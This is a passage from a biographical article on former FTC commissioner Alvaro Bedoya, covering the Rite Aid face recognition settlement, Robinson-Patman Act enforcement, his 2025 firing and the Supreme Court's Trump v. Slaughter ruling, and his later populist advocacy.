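Despite the attention to chatbots, Bedoya said he was still concentrating on the more common AI tools that help make decisions about people, Global Data Review reported. The commission's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, concerned one such tool, face recognition, which Bedoya had earlier examined in *The Perpetual Line-Up*.

From 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Two contractors helped it build a database of "persons of interest" with tens of thousands of images, many of them poor pictures from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. When the software matched a customer to someone in the database, it alerted staff. The agency alleged that employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, ordered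 them to leave, called the police and accused them of theft, sometimes in front of friends or family. Customers did not know about the system, and the company discouraged staff from telling them.

The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. Some customers matched people whom Rite Aid had added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away, and the system flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or asked its vendors whether anyone else had. It did not keep out low-quality images, track the rate of false matches or train its staff adequately. It later switched to software that let employees report bad matches, but did not make sure they did.

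The agency also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mostly white ones. This comparison uses store locations rather than each customer's race, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the software, the images or the way particular stores used them. The distinction mattered less for the legal claim, because the FTC charged that Rite Aid had never looked into such risks. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* identifies the case as the agency's first enforcement action over alleged algorithmic bias under its ban on unfair practices.

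The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell its partners to do the same. If it used another automated biometric system to track or flag people, it would have to notify those it enrolled or acted against, investigate complaints and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The order also required a data security program, because the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on protecting customers' information. No court ruled on the allegations because the case settled. Murphy reported in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* that the company disagreed with the allegations but was pleased to settle.

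The commission approved the case 3–0. All three commissioners were Democrats and both Republican seats were vacant, so the vote does not show whether Republicans agreed.

Bedoya also issued his own statement, in which he encouraged companies to test and monitor automated systems for bias and error, according to DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024). He also urged legislators who wanted stronger protection from biometric surveillance to write it into law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. That appeal qualified what he had said in April. Under existing law, the FTC could punish a company for using face recognition carelessly, but it had no general power to require consent or to keep the software out of shops. Privacy advocates had failed to win similar protections from industry before the 2015 walkout.

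### The Robinson-Patman Act

Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act in 1936 to stop suppliers from giving big chain stores secret discounts that small shops could not get. The Act generally bars a seller from harming competition by charging competing buyers different prices for similar goods. The main exceptions are for price differences that reflect real differences in the seller's costs, respond to changed conditions, or match a competitor's offer in good faith.

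Suppose a distributor sells a case of wine to a corner shop for $100 and to a chain store three blocks away for $80. Delivering to the chain by the truckload saves the distributor $5 a case. The distributor could lawfully charge the chain $95, but the other $15 of the discount needs a different justification, such as a rival distributor's offer to the chain at $80. Without one, the corner shop is paying more only because it is small, and it may lose customers to the chain.

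Enforcement slowed in the 1980s and then stopped. Courts and agencies had come to see efficiency as the purpose of antitrust law, and many thought the act worked against it. Bedoya attacked that view in a September 2022 speech to the Midwest Forum on Fair Markets. He pointed out that the word "efficiency" appears nowhere in the antitrust statutes, while Congress had directly charged the FTC with stopping "unfair methods of competition". By his count, Congress had passed laws demanding fairness for small businesses, in letter or spirit, five times in 60 years.

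His best example was R.F. Buche, who owned 21 grocery stores in South Dakota Indian country, many of them over an hour's drive from the nearest big-box store. Buche's wholesaler combined orders from several independent grocers and could often match the big chains' quantities, but it did not get their prices. If that is right, the savings from large orders cannot explain the whole price difference. During the pandemic, Buche moved goods more than a thousand miles a week between his stores to keep baby formula and ground beef on the shelves.

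In the speech, Bedoya also described a child with cancer in West Virginia. The local pharmacist had the medicine ready, but the company managing the family's drug benefits insisted on mailing it from its own pharmacy, which could take two weeks. Bedoya blamed mergers that had combined 39 pharmacies, insurers and benefit managers into three groups. His argument concerns merger policy, and enforcing the Robinson-Patman Act would do little to address the problem.

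Critics of the act, including the congressionally created Antitrust Modernization Commission, have recommended repealing it because they believe it discourages discounts and harms consumers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Revives Enforcement of the Robinson-Patman Act* (2025). In the wine example, the distributor could comply by charging the corner shop less, but it could also charge the chain more, and the chain's customers would then pay more. Bedoya answered that he knew of no empirical study showing that the act had raised consumer prices in 86 years, though the lack of a study does not prove that it hadn't. His stronger argument is that Congress wrote the prohibition, and an agency that disagrees with a law's economics should ask Congress to repeal it rather than stop enforcing it.

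On December 12, 2024, the FTC sued Southern Glazer's Wine and Spirits, the country's largest wine and spirits distributor. It was the first government case under the act in more than 20 years. The FTC alleged that since at least 2018 the company had charged independent shops far more than chains such as Costco and Kroger for identical bottles, even when the stores were a few blocks apart, and that its costs did not justify the gap. The commission voted 3–2 along party lines to sue. Bedoya wrote a statement that Khan and the third Democrat, Rebecca Slaughter, joined.

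The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The Associated Press' *FTC sues largest US wine and spirits distributor* (2024) reported that Ferguson agreed the FTC should enforce the act but thought it would probably lose this case. He read the law as barring only substantial price discrimination, and he did not think the evidence he had seen showed discrimination that was both extensive and unjustified.

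The agency filed a second suit, against PepsiCo, on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office. The suit alleged that PepsiCo gave Walmart discounts it did not offer to smaller stores. Four days earlier, Bedoya had defended the revival of the act in a *New York Times* article on the closing of local groceries. Ferguson cited the article in his dissent from the PepsiCo suit.

After Ferguson became chairman and Trump fired the Democratic commissioners, the FTC dropped the PepsiCo suit in May 2025 with the support of all three remaining members, as RealClearMarkets' *'Price Discrimination' Is What Enables Lower Prices In the First Place* (2025) recounts. It continued the Southern Glazer's case, which a federal court had refused to dismiss that April, and announced a settlement on October 2, 2026.

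The settlement runs for six years and covers sales to the five largest chains in 26 states. The FTC had alleged discrimination in 33 states but could not show it in seven of them. An independent monitor will compare what chains and nearby independents pay for the same product. If the difference is too large, or if recurring discrimination exceeds $5,000 in a year, Southern can resolve the matter by paying the independent shop 1.5 times the total difference, according to Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026). When the parties announced the terms, a judge still had to approve them.

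Ferguson called the settlement the best outcome for everyone, though he still believed Southern could have justified most of the price differences by its costs, according to WDBO's *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's over claim it discriminated* (2026). The company admitted no wrongdoing and expected no material changes to its pricing. If it is right, independent shops will gain less than Bedoya hoped, and chain shoppers have little reason to fear the higher prices that critics predicted. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Southern's costs justified its discounts.

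### Workers

In his 2022 speech, Bedoya said antitrust was about "your groceries, your prescriptions, your paycheck", and he wanted the FTC to focus on people living paycheck to paycheck. He argued that antitrust law's exemption for organized labor should also protect workers whom companies classify as independent contractors, such as drivers for ride-hailing apps. Without the exemption, contractors who bargain together over pay risk being treated as businesses fixing prices.

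He also voted with the majority on two measures to protect workers. In September 2022 the commission adopted a policy statement on gig work, warning companies that they remained responsible for how they treated workers managed by algorithms. In April 2024 it voted 3–2 to ban most noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, before it took effect.

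## Removal, lawsuit, resignation and later work, 2025–2026

On March 18, 2025, Trump fired Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the last two Democrats on the FTC. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that he was removing them under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. He cited none of the grounds for dismissal listed in the statute. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that ended the dispute 15 months later, quotes his explanation to them.

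Bedoya announced the firing on X and called it illegal. "The president wants the FTC to be a lapdog for his golfing buddies," he wrote, according to Roll Call's *Trump fires Democratic FTC commissioners Slaughter, Bedoya*. He told the *New York Times* that he was still a commissioner and would go to court to make that clear. Trump did not mention any company, donor or case in his message, so Bedoya was inferring the motive.

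Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, said he had "no doubts" about the president's constitutional authority to remove commissioners. In a statement published by the FTC, he called that power "necessary to ensure democratic accountability" and thanked both Democrats for their service. In his view, commissioners answer to a president whom voters can replace. Slaughter appealed to a different kind of accountability. She thought a majority behaves better when members of the other party are in the room and free to tell the public what it is doing.

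Trump didn't need the firings to control the commission's votes. Khan's resignation had left it split 2–2, but a Senate committee had approved a third Republican, Mark Meador, by 20–8 the week before the firings, and the full Senate confirmed him in April. Slaughter conceded that removing opposition voices might not change what Trump's majority could do.

### Humphrey's Executor

The two Democrats had a Supreme Court precedent about their own agency, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. William Humphrey was a conservative FTC commissioner whom Herbert Hoover had appointed to a seven-year term. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The court ruled unanimously for the estate in 1935.

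In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a fired postmaster in Portland, Oregon, the Supreme Court had held that presidents may dismiss executive officers at will. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the court limited *Myers* to "purely executive" officers and said that FTC commissioners were not in that category. The agency helped Congress by investigating subjects for it and helped courts by recommending remedies. The court called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that Congress could protect the commissioners from dismissal. After the ruling, Congress created many more agencies on the same model.

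The facts of the 2025 firings closely resembled those of Humphrey's Executor, which gave Bedoya and Slaughter a strong case in any court bound by that precedent. Their position was much weaker in the Supreme Court, which could overrule the precedent and had been narrowing it for years. In 2020 the Court had refused to extend its protection from removal without cause to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

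### The lawsuit and the resignation

Bedoya and Slaughter sued on March 27, according to a timeline in the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing FTC Commissioners* (2025). They asked for a declaration that the firings were illegal and an order returning them to work. The Justice Department answered that the modern FTC had far more power than the agency the court had considered in 1935.

Judge Loren AliKhan heard the case in Washington on May 20 and said siding with the president would mean overturning *Humphrey's Executor*. Days later the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. The two-page order did not mention *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accused her colleagues of overruling the precedent "by fiat", as Broadband Breakfast's *Bedoya Resigns From FTC, Seeks to Remain in Lawsuit* (2025) reports.

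Bedoya resigned on June 9. He told the court in a declaration that the government had denied him the pay and benefits he was owed as a commissioner, and that he could "no longer afford to go without any source of income for my family". Because he maintained that he still held the office, ethics rules limited his outside work even though he received no salary. In a social media statement quoted in MediaPost's *Ousted FTC Commissioner Bedoya Steps Down*, he called serving as an FTC commissioner "a dream job" but said his first job was to take care of his family.

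Bedoya wanted to remain a plaintiff. He dropped his demand for reinstatement but sought back pay, and said he would not "just sit here" while Trump's appointees gutted and politicized the agencies that protect consumers and competition. Two days later, AliKhan ordered both sides to explain whether he still had standing, meaning enough of a personal stake in the outcome to sue.

On July 17, Judge AliKhan dismissed Bedoya's claims as moot because he had resigned and the court could no longer return him to his job. A claim for back pay can sometimes prevent such a case from becoming moot, as it did for Humphrey's estate, but the commissioners had sued mainly to get their jobs back. In the same decision, AliKhan ruled for Slaughter and barred officials from interfering with her work.

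### Trump v. Slaughter

Slaughter continued the lawsuit without him. On September 2, 2025, a divided appeals court refused to suspend AliKhan's order and said the government had no prospect of winning, because *Humphrey's Executor* had settled the issue. Chief Justice John Roberts temporarily blocked the order six days later. On September 22 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep Slaughter out of office and took the case before the appeals court had decided the appeal. Kagan wrote that the majority, "stay order by stay order", had handed the president full control of agencies that Congress had meant to protect, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

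The justices heard argument on December 8 and ruled for Trump, again 6–3, on June 29, 2026. Roberts began the majority opinion with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that no president can do that alone and that the officials who help are using the president's power. The president therefore has to be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts, Roberts argued, because otherwise voters cannot know whom to blame.

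Roberts's main historical evidence came from 1789, when the First Congress was setting up the executive departments. The House deleted a clause saying the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs, because the wording might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had. Roberts took this as proof that the Constitution gives the president the removal power, and that Congress therefore cannot restrict it.

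The 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, depended on the FTC exercising "no part of the executive power". Roberts noted that the court had already conceded in 1988 that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. Today the agency enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides some cases in-house and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts called the 1935 decision "a result in search of a rationale" and overruled what was left of it.

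Slaughter had asked the court to uphold limits on removal whenever Congress had reasonable grounds for them. Roberts answered that Congress could then shield the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department from the president. The objection has force because Slaughter offered no clear limit on which agencies Congress could protect. She also didn't defend the 1935 ruling's claim that the FTC has no executive power, so she was relying on a precedent whose reasoning she could not fully adopt.

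Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. In her view, the House decided in the 1789 debate only that presidents could remove officers when Congress said nothing, and did not consider whether Congress could set limits. She pointed to early bodies that she considered at least partly independent, such as a commission on the national debt whose members included the chief justice and the vice president. For-cause rules protect the leaders of dozens of modern agencies, and she thought such a long practice deserved significant weight.

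Roberts replied that most members of that commission were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire at any time, and that the president could have removed the other two from the commission while leaving them in their main jobs. As for modern practice, the court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983 even though Congress had written nearly 300 such provisions into law over 50 years.

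Sotomayor criticized the majority's theory as "simultaneously all encompassing yet also subject to necessary but undefined exceptions", in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal. Roberts declined to decide whether the ruling reached the Federal Reserve or specialized courts such as the Tax Court. He suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. But the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for banks, which looks like executive work by Roberts's description. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while she contested Trump's attempt to fire her.

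The ruling almost certainly ends similar protections at other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). It also weakens the rule that no party may hold more than three FTC seats, because a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The case did not concern that rule directly. Trump had already dismissed members and left their seats empty in this way (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In November 2026 he nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the FTC, as a commissioner (Appel, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*, 2026).

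### When Bedoya's service ended

Sources differ on when Bedoya left office. He served until March 18, 2025, according to his official biography on the FTC website, or until his resignation in June, according to his profile at the American Economic Liberties Project, the anti-monopoly group he later joined.

The date Bedoya left office depends on whether Trump had the power to fire him. If Trump did not, Bedoya remained a commissioner for almost 12 more weeks, unpaid and shut out of the agency, until he resigned in June. AliKhan's reasoning about Slaughter supports that view, because she treated Trump's action as only a "purported removal". If the statute's protection against removal was unconstitutional, as the Supreme Court held, the firing took effect at once and Bedoya was no longer a commissioner when he resigned.

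The Supreme Court's reasoning therefore supports the FTC's date. But the Court did not rule on Bedoya's case, and no other court decided his claim on the merits. Roberts noted in a footnote that Bedoya had "formally resigned from his position on the FTC" and that only Slaughter's claims remained. Bedoya's claim would very likely have failed as hers did, since Trump fired them on the same day, for the same stated reason and under the same law. Even if he had won, his term was due to expire on September 25, 2026, less than three months after the ruling.

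### A turn to populism

Soon after the firing, Bedoya spoke to tens of thousands of people at a Denver rally on the Fighting Oligarchy tour, led by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He described the FTC as an independent agency that takes powerful businessmen to court and wins. The appearance was in some tension with his assurance to senators in 2021 that a commissioner has to set personal politics aside, because he still insisted that he was a commissioner. But he was also defending the agency's independence just after the president had fired him.

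Later in 2025, The New Republic published his essay "How I Became a Populist". In it he recalled the posts that had nearly blocked his confirmation, including one calling Trump a racist, and noted that no Republican senator had voted for him. He wrote that he used to see the country's defining fight as left against right, but had come to worry more about "the money at the top crushing everyone underneath". He attributed the change to his time at the FTC. He had already made much of the same argument in his 2022 speech on fairness for small businesses, so his emphasis had changed more than his views.

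Bedoya also criticized his own party. In *Stop Listening to Oligarchs!*, an interview with the news outlet Zeteo, he discussed the Democrats' failure to run on a populist, anti-corporate platform in 2024.

Bedoya became a senior adviser at the American Economic Liberties Project. In 2026 he also started a podcast, *The Fair Fight with Alvaro & Max*, with Max M. Miller, who had advised him on competition at the FTC. They bring together guests with very different jobs. One episode paired a corn and soybean farmer with an immigrant who drives for ride-share apps in New York. Bedoya said both were close to bankruptcy because the Iran war had raised fertilizer and gasoline prices. In another, a long-haul trucker and a Subway franchise owner compared notes on taking orders from a larger company and organizing against it, according to WTOP's *Fired FTC commissioner continues protecting consumers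 with new podcast* (2026).

### AI companies and organized workers

On May 20, 2026, Washington Monthly published Bedoya's essay *AI companies want to monetize what makes us human*. He was struck by how much more ambitious the companies were than the politicians who were supposed to protect the public. He wrote that the companies were "shattering" the social contract rather than renegotiating it, and making billions, while members of Congress held roundtables about "guardrails". He suggested listening less to Congress and more to performers, whose unions had organized to resist AI.

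In his 2023 speech on generative AI, Bedoya had argued that existing law covered generative AI companies and that regulators should use it. By 2026 he was out of office, Trump's appointees ran the FTC, and he was looking to organized labor. These positions are compatible because workers can bargain over uses of AI that no law forbids. Actors are unusually well placed to bargain, though, because they have long-established unions and studios still want particular faces and voices. Most American workers have no union, and freelancers who bargain together face the antitrust risk that Bedoya had raised at the FTC.

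### Response to the Supreme Court

Bedoya discussed the ruling with Rachel Maddow on MS NOW the evening the court announced it. He said the justices had decided that Wall Street bankers deserved an independent regulator "while the rest of us schmucks get stuck with the loyalists". He feared that the FTC would decide cases by how much each side had given to the president rather than by which side was right, according to TheWrap's *Former FTC Commissioner Warns Rachel Maddow* (2026). He named small businesses that have to sell through Amazon as an example of who might suffer.

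Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared part of this concern. In a separate opinion, he warned that a president could now direct many agencies at once against a business that had fallen out of favor. His remedy was to take lawmaking and judicial powers away from the agencies, whereas Bedoya wanted strong agencies that the president could not command.

Bedoya had less support for his claim that the court had also made Trump immune from bribery charges if a chief executive bought his cryptocurrency or donated to his White House ballroom. He was referring to *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave presidents broad immunity for official acts but did not protect private acts and left some room for a bribery prosecution.

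Three days later he told Democracy Now!, in *Rule of Law vs. Rule of Billionaires* (2026), that only a different court or a constitutional amendment could bring back independent agencies. He favored both. He complained about justices over 70 and lifetime appointments, and said Congress could change the court by passing a law. Congress can add seats by ordinary law, but many scholars think ending life tenure would require an amendment.

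The amendment Bedoya proposed would ban monopolies. He noted that Thomas Jefferson had repeatedly urged James Madison to put such a ban in the Bill of Rights. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A ban on monopolies would not by itself restore the protection from removal that Bedoya and Slaughter had lost. To do that, the amendment would have to let Congress limit the president's power to fire the people who enforce it.
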